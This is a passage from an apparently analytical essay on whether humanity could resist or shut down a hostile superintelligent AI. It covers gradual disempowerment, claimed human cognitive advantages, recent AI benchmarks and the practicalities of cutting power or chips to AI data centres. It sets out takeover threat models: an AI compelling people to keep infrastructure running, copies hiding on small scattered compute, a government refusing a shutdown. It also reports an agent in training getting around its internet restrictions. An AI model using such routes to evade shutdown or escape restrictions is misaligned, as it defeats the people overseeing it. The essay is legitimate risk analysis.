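Displacement doesn't require a conflict. According to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as railways and the telegraph spread. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that people had repeatedly predicted the decline of the horse and been wrong. Then engines became good enough to replace horses on roads and farms. The figures below are from Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*.

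| Year | Horses and mules in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 million |
| 1915 | 26.5 million |
| 1930 | 18.9 million |
| 1940 | 13.9 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million |

Between 1920 and 1954, the number of tractors on American farms rose from about 246,000 to 4.69 million (Southeast AgNet, 2026). Tractors replaced horses and mules mostly because they were cheaper, even though the animals' work hadn't become any worse. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a 1943 study in which using a tractor instead of mules for certain jobs cut operating costs by up to 50% per acre. From 1948 to 1958, about 40% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms went to slaughter, mostly for pet food.

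The economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to these horses in 1983. He joked that if horses could have voted, they might have obtained "the necessary appropriation from Congress", according to *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016). The main weakness of the comparison is that people, unlike horses, can vote and own property. Brynjolfsson (2017) adds on a slide that "humans can revolt."

Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, objects that horses had basically one job, while people have many. For the demand for human work to fall to zero, no spending could pay for human work at any point in the supply chain. That seems a long way off, but workers could lose most of their bargaining power well before then. The number of horses never reached zero either. EquiManagement's *Horse Industry Statistics Veterinarians Should Know* gives a recent estimate of 6.7 million. Most of today's horses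 exist because people enjoy riding and keeping them, so their future depends on their owners' tastes.

### Could people lose power without a fight?

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they couldn't function without them. Employers needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, anyone who insisted on using people would fall behind, and those in power would have less reason to care what ordinary people wanted. Losing influence in one area would also reduce it in others. People with less money, for example, would have less say in politics, and so less chance of changing the rules that made them poorer. All this could happen without anyone planning it or any AI seizing power.

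This process could affect a conflict even if it was never completed. People's head start consists of factories, weapons and money, and they might already have let AI systems run these because it was profitable. An AI that later turned against them would then start with much of what it needed.

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would still own the machines. If nobody earned wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and if AIs did earn money, governments could tax it. People would also still choose which films to watch and products to buy. The essay accepts that most people could lose their influence, but argues that there is no good reason why the few dozen people who control the leading governments and AI companies would give up theirs. Its guess is that everyone losing power, even though AI developers have learned to make AI do what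 they intend, is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by AIs with the wrong goals.

This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but it gives little reassurance about a contest with an AI. Ownership protects people only while courts and police enforce it. If AI systems did most of the enforcing, the owners would depend on the AIs' obedience. A few dozen powerful people would also be much easier to persuade or threaten than a society in which millions must cooperate to get anything done.

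Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that such scenarios leave out resistance. In them, each loss of human influence leads to another, and nobody organises to stop it. He argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so fear of AI could cause major social conflict long before machines had replaced everyone. He is surely right that people would resist, at least in some countries, but resistance doesn't always work, and a country that limited its use of AI might fall behind one that didn't.

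People can rely on a machine without losing power to it, just as passengers rely completely on a pilot but can choose another airline next time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places the danger at the point where people permanently lose any realistic way of changing the arrangement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants, rather than against machines alone. That could hide a shift in power, because a human would still appear to be in charge even if the assistant was making most of the decisions.

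*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow process would give people time to notice and respond. Japan used about 50 years to catch up with its rivals. The horses' decline after 1915 lasted roughly 45 years, but the time didn't help them because they couldn't understand or change what was happening. People are far more like the Japanese in this respect, provided they can still get honest information about what their AI systems are doing.

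### Which cases do people remember?

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a surprising victory makes a better story than an expected one, so people hear too much about Adwa and too little about the many battles that the stronger side won, as at Omdurman. But people also hear too much about memorable conquests. Far fewer know what happened to Narváez after Cortés defeated him. In 1528 he landed in Florida and marched inland with about 300 men in search of another rich empire. Narváez was not among the four who reached Mexico City eight years later.

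Kokotajlo denies choosing his cases unfairly. He says the conquistadors didn't have many failures for each success, and that three such conquests by people from one small region can't be a coincidence. He is probably right about the coincidence but not about the failures. Maya fighters killed about half the men of a Spanish expedition in 1517, and Spain needed almost 20 years to establish itself in Yucatán. The last independent Maya kingdom didn't fall until 1697. Kokotajlo also found Albuquerque by looking for a third success, so he couldn't learn from that search how often similar expeditions failed.

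The history of the Spanish conquests suggests that centralised empires fell faster than decentralised peoples such as the Maya and the Mapuche. The modern world is only partly decentralised, because many of its roughly 200 governments rely on the same software and the same few suppliers of computing.

Arreguín-Toft's list avoids some of this bias because it doesn't depend on which wars people find interesting. But it includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, so it leaves out peoples that surrendered at once and rulers who lost as quickly as the nawab did at Plassey. Since weak sides are more likely to fight when they think they have a chance, their 28.5% success rate probably overstates how often they keep their independence. The list also leaves out invasions that never happened because a strong country expected too much trouble, and including them would make the weak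 look more successful.

Expecting an easy victory, strong countries also started many of the wars they lost. A superintelligence would presumably misjudge its chances less often, so people might do worse against it than weak countries have done against strong ones.

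## Do humans have an ability that machines cannot match?

Guerrillas who beat stronger armies usually had something the armies lacked, such as the patience to keep fighting for decades. Many people expect humans to have a similar advantage over any AI, and they suggest creativity, intuition, common sense or real understanding. This objection claims both that some human ability is permanently out of reach for machines and that this ability would decide a contest. People often argue for one claim and take the other for granted. Kevin Kelly points out in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that a squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns. No person can do that, but the squirrel's memory doesn't stop people from cutting down the wood where it lives.

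A superintelligence, by definition, exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. If machines could never have an ability that good strategy or research requires, nobody could build a superintelligence, and people would not have to compete with one. A uniquely human ability could therefore help people win only if a machine could be superintelligent without it and the ability were still important enough to decide the contest.

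### Can a machine do anything new?

Ada Lovelace made the best-known case that machines can't be original. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied that Lovelace was describing the machine she knew, and that her evidence gave her no reason to expect more. He wrote that machines often surprised him, and that people think this is impossible because they assume anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He also expected that people would teach machines instead of writing out every step, and that the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the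 machine.

That describes today's training of AI models well. Nobody told KataGo to play the move that ruined Shin Jin-seo's month of preparation, and AI models have settled mathematical questions that people couldn't. A critic can still say the models only recombine what people taught them, but Turing doubted that anyone could be sure their own original work was different.

Even an AI that never had a new idea could be dangerous. The winning side at Omdurman used guns it already had, and an AI could do a lot of damage with known weapons and kinds of fraud.

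Turing collected similar claims about what machines would never do, such as learn from experience, use words properly or fall in love. He thought people were generalising from the machines they had seen, as English children might decide that everybody speaks English. Learning from experience and using words properly no longer seem beyond machines.

Turing's forecast for the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, was too early but otherwise fairly good. He predicted that by about 2000, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. No program had managed that by then. Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that questioners who talked with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. The researchers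 had told the model to adopt a particular personality, and it did much worse without one. Five minutes of small talk is a weak test of intelligence, but passing for a person online would be very useful to a hostile AI.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to prove that no machine can match a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). The argument relies on Gödel's theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with fixed rules for deriving further statements. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial.

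1. Suppose a machine can do all the mathematics that a person can. It follows fixed rules, so everything it can prove about arithmetic belongs to some formal system, F.
2. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a statement about arithmetic, G, that is true if and only if F can't prove it.
3. If F proved G, it could also check that proof and so prove G's denial, which would make F inconsistent.
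4. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is true.
5. A person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
6. The person can therefore do something the machine can't. The same reasoning applies to every other machine, so the human mind isn't a machine.

The usual objection, which Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is to step 5. The reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. That may be possible for a simple system, but a system with all of a mathematician's abilities would be far too complicated for anyone to check.

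People can't establish their own consistency either. If a mathematician's reasoning amounted to a consistent formal system, then by another of Gödel's theorems it couldn't prove its own consistency. People can also be confident that their reasoning is consistent and be wrong. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few logical axioms that seemed obvious to him. In 1902, while the second volume of Frege's work was at the printer, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

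Lucas replied that people are fundamentally consistent because they correct their contradictions when they find them. But a machine could also do this, and wanting to be consistent doesn't prove that one is. C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this doesn't make them cleverer than Lucas.

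Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve, and his theorems don't settle which is true.

Even a sound version of Lucas's argument would not help humans in a conflict, because the ability machines lacked would be recognising the truth of certain extremely long statements about whole numbers, and no battle depends on those. Turing had already noticed another weakness in 1950: a person could catch out only one machine at a time, and a different machine might be able to answer the question. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but AI models can also guess, and military command and hacking rarely require proof.

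### Common sense, understanding and complexity

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave a better account of what was wrong with the AI of his time. He argued that experts don't work by following rules. A good driver or chess player sees at once what matters because of long practice, and the driver also relies on having a body. Programmers were trying to write common sense down as a list of facts, but a program would need rules for deciding which facts were relevant, then rules for applying those rules, and so on without end.

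Dreyfus was largely right about programs built from hand-written rules, but less right about machines in general. He mocked the chess programs of the 1960s, and in 1967 he lost a game to one. Neural networks later learned from examples, so nobody had to write the rules down. KataGo's network suggests good moves before any search, which is quite close to what Dreyfus meant by an expert's intuition. Turing had accepted in 1950 that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation, such as a traffic light that shows red and green together, but he replied that human behaviour might still follow laws of nature, even if nobody could list them.

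The most famous argument about machine understanding has almost no bearing on whether humans could defeat a superintelligent AI. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook. He uses it to answer written questions in Chinese so well that native speakers can't tell he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Many critics reply that the whole system of man, room and rulebook understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. But Searle assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. On the same assumption, a machine could give an army orders as good as a human's without understanding them.

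Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that no computer will ever have human-level intelligence. They treat a human being as a complex system that keeps changing and responds to its surroundings in new ways. Computers can run only mathematical models, and they argue that nobody can write equations that model such a system's behaviour well enough, and that data about its past won't represent its future.

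The argument's weak point is its assumption that a machine has to model a person to perform as well as one. Turing answered a related objection about the nervous system with the example of an analogue computer that gives slightly different values for pi each time. A digital computer couldn't predict the next value, but it could choose plausible ones with about the right frequency. Similarly, a language model can't predict exactly what someone will say next, but it can write something that the person might well have said. Landgrebe and Smith's book, which came out about three months before ChatGPT, included chapters on why machines won't master language or social interaction. AI models have since changed people's minds more effectively than champion debaters.

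If they are right about complex systems, an AI would at least struggle to predict how society would respond to an attack. Adam Elkus argues in The New Atlantis' *AI Can’t Beat Stupid* (2023) that this would be a serious obstacle. In stories about an AI takeover, he says, people face all kinds of difficulties but the machine faces none, even though it depends on people to act for it. Vladimir Putin commanded a whole state when he invaded Ukraine, but his subordinates told him what he wanted to hear. Uber and Lyft drivers have worked together to trick the companies' software into raising prices. An AI's human helpers might likewise lie to it and cheat it.

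Elkus admits that none of this decisively refutes the takeover stories. It is still a good reason to doubt any plan that needs thousands of people to do as they are told. But the people organising a defence would have the same difficulty. In Elkus's own example, American health officials were trying to help but failed to get everyone to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Does intelligence have a single scale?

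Kelly expects AIs to surpass people in many ways but not in every way, citing the engineering rule that "you cannot optimize every dimension." He argues that a mind that does everything will do nothing very well, and that specialised minds will beat it. He also asks what evidence there is that human intelligence isn't already at or near the maximum.

Chess and Go programs answer the last question, at least for those two games. Kelly's engineering rule looks weaker now than when he wrote the essay. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks systems that control robots, and general language models hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. A general AI could also use specialised tools, as a person uses a calculator, so it wouldn't have to be the best at everything itself.

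Russell thinks a machine could win against people without exceeding them on every dimension. He says Kelly's reasoning implies that people aren't smarter than chimpanzees, because chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories, and that this is "cold comfort to the chimpanzees". Later tests on trained students cast doubt on the memory result, but Russell's argument would still work with the squirrel as the example.

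Kelly still has a point that abilities can be uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defends a newer version of his view. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues that reducing this to one number always requires arbitrary choices. AI systems will probably combine superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. This view and Russell's reply can both be true, because a system with no definite place on a single scale can still beat people in a conflict, unless its errors happen to be in the tasks that decide the outcome.

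### A test that people found easy

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of AI, has spent years looking for puzzles that people can solve and machines can't. Each puzzle in its first test, ARC-AGI-1, showed a few examples of a change to a grid of coloured squares, and the solver had to work out the rule. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), AI systems scored below 20% on that test from 2019 until 2024.

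The foundation describes its latest test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of 135 simple video games, each with several levels, and the player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so general knowledge is little help. The test rewards players for learning quickly:

score for a level = (number of moves a typical successful person needed / number of moves the AI needed)²

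An AI that takes twice as many moves as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and doing slightly better than the person earns a small bonus.

In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough for major innovations were "still well outside our reach". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the games, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory.

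The standard software lets a model carry only its written notes from one move to the next. OpenAI's method also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. The choice of method mattered a lot, because TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's method when the testers turned its reasoning setting off. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. But the human players could remember their thoughts between moves, so the higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with people.

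The foundation often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for the scores above. Its figures add up to 145 finished attempts out of 342, or 42%. Only two of 14 people finished the game called bp35. So in March the models were far behind most people, but by September Astra was doing better than a typical person.

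With OpenAI's method, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of the game levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage here even after machines could finish the games, because a machine would need more trial and error.

Some of the improvement could have come from practice on similar games. The foundation suspects this happened with its earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number for each colour in a puzzle even though nobody had told it the code. But the private games in ARC-AGI-3 share few mechanics with the public ones, so practice is less useful. People are also still much cheaper. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each attempt, plus $5 if they finished.

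ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. A real conflict would have neither. Even so, learning an unfamiliar situation from a few tries was one of the best candidates for an ability that only people had, and people's lead in this version of it lasted less than six months. Predicting that every other human advantage will disappear as quickly would mean generalising from a few cases, as the people Turing criticised did. But anyone who wants to rely on such an advantage in a conflict needs a reason to expect it to last.

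### Where people still lead

People were still ahead at several tasks in late 2026. Some comparisons in the table come from early in the year and are probably out of date.

| Task | Best AI result | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading clocks with hands (early 2026) | 50.1% | 90.1% |
| Everyday tasks on a computer (early 2026) | 66.3% | About 72% |
| Household tasks with a real robot (early 2026) | 12% | Not given |
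| Picking up and placing objects with a real robot (November) | 68% | Not given |
| Complete jobs in a simulated workplace, using a robot's body (November) | 0 of 16 | Not given |
| Cooperative platform game (November) | 14% | 84% |

The clock result is from the United Nations University (UNU), and the next two are from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The clock result shows a strange gap in ability, since the same generation of models won gold medals in mathematics. But being able to read a clock face seems unlikely to decide a war.

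Physical work matters more, because an AI would need someone or something to build and repair machines for it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could keep its notes and code. It then tried each task in ten new scenes.

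In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It could play a toy piano and sort items on a conveyor belt. But none of the nine models put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts they put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack. The models were so bad at grasping that when the robot succeeded in moving a box to a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between its palms. In a separate trial, seven of the nine models broke a dish they had been told was fragile.

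Longer jobs are harder still. In a test called Robots' Last Exam on 28 November, nine models attempted 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops, laboratories and offices. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of them when it controlled floating grippers that could move anywhere. No model completed any job when controlling a robot with a body and two arms, though Fable did complete 46 of 80 short tasks that were each set up in advance. A job fails if one step goes wrong, so a robot with a 90% chance of success at each of 20 steps would finish only 12% of the time.

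Real robots have similar problems. *HEIR* (2026) tested six robot-control models on household scenes and found that they often failed badly without extra training. After training, the best of the three tested on a real robot succeeded in 41 of 60 attempts to pick up an object and put it somewhere else.

Robots are also improving fast. On five tests that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to late November 2026, after rising from 17% to 25% over the previous year. Playground, which sells evaluations to robot companies, projects that another year at this pace would bring the best system to about 90% on the hardest tasks in one of the main real-robot tests. Three months is a short basis for a projection, and Playground accepts that robots are still slow and that most real-robot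 tasks remain unsolved.

Part of the problem is the software between the model and the robot, which people can fix without a better model. The company Robocurve asked GPT-6 Astra to stand three bottles upright with robotic arms. Better controls raised the model's success rate from five out of ten attempts to ten out of ten, and cut the typical time from about 17 minutes to four.

Human manual skill is therefore an advantage today and the best candidate for an ability that would matter in a conflict. But no argument shows that machines can't acquire it. It also wouldn't protect people if they used it on the AI's behalf, either for pay or because they didn't know who was giving the orders.

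Cooperation may be another human advantage. In Skillprint's *Which AI Collaborates Best with Humans?* (2026), players joined by a virtual rope had to get through eight levels of a platform game together. Teams of people won 84% of their games and teams of AI models won 14%, and the models did worse as their teams grew from two to four. By contrast, hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised themselves in July, but they could leave messages and wait, while players in the game had to time their jumps. Skillprint's result comes from a press release, and the human teams played only 25 games.

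### Do people add anything to a stronger machine?

If some AI tools remained under human control, people could use them against a superintelligent AI. People working with a weaker AI might then beat a stronger one, if human judgement added enough. The most famous example used to support this idea comes from Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion.

Kasparov's essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) describes a 2005 online "freestyle" tournament where players could use any help they liked. Teams of people and computers beat even the strongest computers playing alone. The winners were two American amateurs, not grandmasters, who used three ordinary computers and were very good at deciding which positions to examine more deeply. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with computers could matter more than the strength of either the player or the machine.

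People still seemed to be helping nine years later. Kelly has often cited a 2014 freestyle event in which human-computer teams won 53 games and computers playing alone won 42, although those totals don't show how good the people or the computers on each side were. Engines have become much stronger since then. In top correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, nearly all games now end in draws. People may no longer add anything, or both sides may play so well that a human contribution wouldn't show in the results.

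Some simple arithmetic explains why human help becomes less useful. Suppose a machine makes the right decision with probability m. A person checks its decisions, corrects a share c of the wrong ones and mistakenly overrules a share w of the right ones. Then

team's success rate = m + c(1 − m) − wm

Suppose a person corrects 30% of a machine's mistakes and overrules 10% of its good decisions. If the machine is right 60% of the time on its own, the person raises that to 66%. If the machine is right 99% of the time, the person lowers that to 89%. To improve on the better machine while still correcting 30% of its mistakes, the person would have to overrule fewer than one in 330 of its good decisions.

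Experiments outside chess show much the same pattern. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. Decision tasks showed losses, while tasks that involved creating something showed some gains.

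A randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem among doctors. Fifty American doctors worked through written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 in addition to the usual reference sources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4 could get the better answer from it but often didn't use it. Training might help, but mostly by teaching doctors when to accept the machine's answer unchanged.

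People may still be better at leading a team. In Skillprint's game, teams of two people and one AI did better when a person, rather than the AI, set the strategy. That fits the pattern in the experiments, because people were already better at the game.

The attack on KataGo is more hopeful, since Kellin Pelrine learned a trick from a program and then used it more flexibly than the program could. He didn't need to be better than KataGo at Go in general. Human judgement might likewise help a weaker AI find and exploit a stronger one's mistakes, even if it made the weaker AI's ordinary decisions slightly worse.

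People would also have a reason to check their AI tools even if checking didn't improve decisions, because a tool might secretly be working for the other side. Having people approve each important step would make betrayal harder, but it would slow the human side down and rely on people to notice bad advice from a system that was usually right.

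## Could people cut off the machines an AI runs on?

Robots are still bad at the physical work that keeps AI models running. A model can act only while chips are running it, and people make those chips, supply them with electricity and replace them when they break. So a common reply to stories about an AI takeover is that people could pull the plug.

### What an AI needs from people

Electricity is the most urgent need. In November 2026 the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracked was at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs chips for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was second, with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, was third, with 824. Epoch AI expects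 such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so the real order could easily be different.

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre also needs pumps, fans and often water for cooling. Epoch AI usually assumes that cooling and other overheads add 20% to the power needs of a site run by a company like Amazon. On that assumption, New Carlisle would need about 1,240 megawatts at full load. If the cooling failed, its servers would have to shut down within minutes.

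Very few factories can make the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced ones used in AI, according to the German broadcaster DW. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including much simpler chips, was 69.9% in 2025, and its sales were almost ten times those of Samsung, its closest rival (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*, 2026). That share reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, Focus Taiwan reported in September. TSMC also does the advanced packaging that AI chips need, according to Tom's Hardware.

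TSMC's competitors Intel and Samsung both had chips of the new "2-nanometre" generation on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But all three companies buy the machines that print the finest circuit patterns from a single Dutch supplier, ASML.

Hardware also breaks. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults, mostly in hardware, interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Still, a data centre can run without repairs for longer than this suggests. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed steel tank on the seabed off Orkney, powered through a cable from the shore. Nobody could repair them, but they failed at one eighth the rate of similar servers on land.

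Some of these needs would bring an AI down much sooner than others.

| What people supply | When an AI would feel the loss |
|---|---|
| Electricity | At once, or after hours or days at sites with backup generators |
| Cooling | Within minutes |
| Repairs and spare parts | Over months or years |
| New chips | Over years, though the AI would stop growing sooner |

If a tenth of an AI's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would still have half of them after six and a half years. So people could shut it down quickly only by cutting off its electricity or cooling. Cutting off the supply of new chips would stop the AI from growing but leave it years to find a way around the cutoff.

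### Why this seems to favour people

People depend less on AI than it does on them, since they managed without today's models ten years ago and no AI has ever managed without people. The machines are also concentrated, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power at just 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of that computing power worldwide at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

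Karnofsky expects that AIs would win, but he accepts in his Cold Takes post that if everyone could see the AIs were hostile, people could drastically reduce the AIs' numbers by attacking or shutting down a few areas. In June, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would soon have the computing power of about 1.1 million H100 chips. At the 2025 rate of about fifteen digital workers per chip, switching off that one site would remove about 16 million digital workers.

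Physical dependence also limits what an AI could do with weapons. In 2025 Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove themselves wrong. Vermeer summarises the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*:

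- Nuclear war would be a catastrophe but probably wouldn't kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads.
- Engineered diseases were a plausible extinction threat, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- Greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could make the Earth uninhabitable, if an AI could get people to produce enormous quantities without anyone stopping it.

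The RAND team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that goal, control key physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep working without people to maintain it. Without that last ability, a successful attack would also destroy the AI, because if enough people died, the infrastructure it depends on "would almost certainly shut down" (report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

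That is good evidence against a sudden extermination by anything like today's AI, but people could lose a conflict without going extinct. The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies such dangers, replies to RAND that an AI that had already gained control would be in no hurry and could order some people to kill others. It could also order people to run the power stations.

An AI can depend on people without needing their consent. Spain's rulers in Peru relied on native labour, and most of the East India Company's soldiers were Indian. Rulers depend on their subjects for food and taxes, and often stay in power because the subjects can't all refuse at once. An AI might not have to threaten anyone, because power-station crews already work for wages and rarely ask what the electricity is for.

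### What pulling the plug would take

People would have to notice the threat in time, and how much time they had would depend on what the AI was doing. OpenAI's nine-day delay in July was very long for stopping a break-in, but a delay of that length would hardly matter against an AI that still needed several years to build its own power supply. A delay would be much worse if the AI had used it to copy itself widely or do permanent damage.

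They would also have to know where the AI was running. Strong AI systems run across multiple computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Epoch AI's site list shows Anthropic using six large data centres owned by three other companies. The 86 sites in the larger survey hold only 44% of AI computing power, so switching them all off would leave more than half running.

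Even a small number of surviving chips could be dangerous. About 10,000 H100 chips, or 1% of Colossus 2, could run 150,000 digital workers at the 2025 rate. The chips and their cooling would need very roughly 10 megawatts, a little more than 1% of the power San Diego uses. A superintelligence might need much more computing power for each copy, in which case fewer copies could hide on the same chips. The copies would also run more slowly if the chips were scattered.

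The people who control the machines would then have to agree to cut them off. They could include a developer, several data-centre owners, the power companies and at least one government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for the country and recommend a response. The exercise involved only one government, though, and agreement between governments would probably be harder to reach.

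Countries could more easily agree to shut an AI down because most of the large data centres Epoch AI tracks are in the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in China has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in the United States, according to Epoch AI. But an AI might need only one country to keep its machines on. A government would have a reason to if it doubted the warning about the AI, or thought the AI was helping it against a rival.

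Some proposals would settle the decision in advance. Axios reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which could take effect before people had finished discussing the problem. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would stop working without a valid licence. It suggested that countries with access to such chips coordinate to put this feature in every cutting-edge AI chip.

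Finally, people would have to accept the cost. Suppose a shutdown costs C, losing the conflict would cost L, and p is the chance that the shutdown prevents that loss. The shutdown is worth its cost if

p × L > C, or p > C/L

If losing to the AI would be a thousand times as bad as the shutdown, a chance of losing above 0.1% is enough to justify shutting it down. But whoever gives the order has to answer for harm that is certain, and can't prove afterwards that there would have been a disaster. Every false alarm would make the next order harder to give. A shutdown also does more harm as hospitals, banks and power companies start to rely on AI. Spending on AI data centres, hardware and networks alone came to 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI.

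### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, developers were sometimes willing to accept part of this loss. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

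OpenAI went further in late September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models and stop running them with tools. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards.

These pauses show that a developer can stop its own systems when it knows where they are. Nobody had to cut off a city's electricity or persuade a foreign government, and the companies could keep selling other models. None of the paused systems had spread beyond its developer's control or resisted shutdown. By November, researchers were testing a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pauses don't seem to have delayed the company for long.

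Politicians have also begun to take an interest. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an August article on US congressman Ted Lieu's website, cites both companies' incidents to argue for a kill switch. But it is much easier to support a kill switch after a hacking incident than to use one when doing so would shut down part of the economy.

### Would a superintelligence wait until it was safe?

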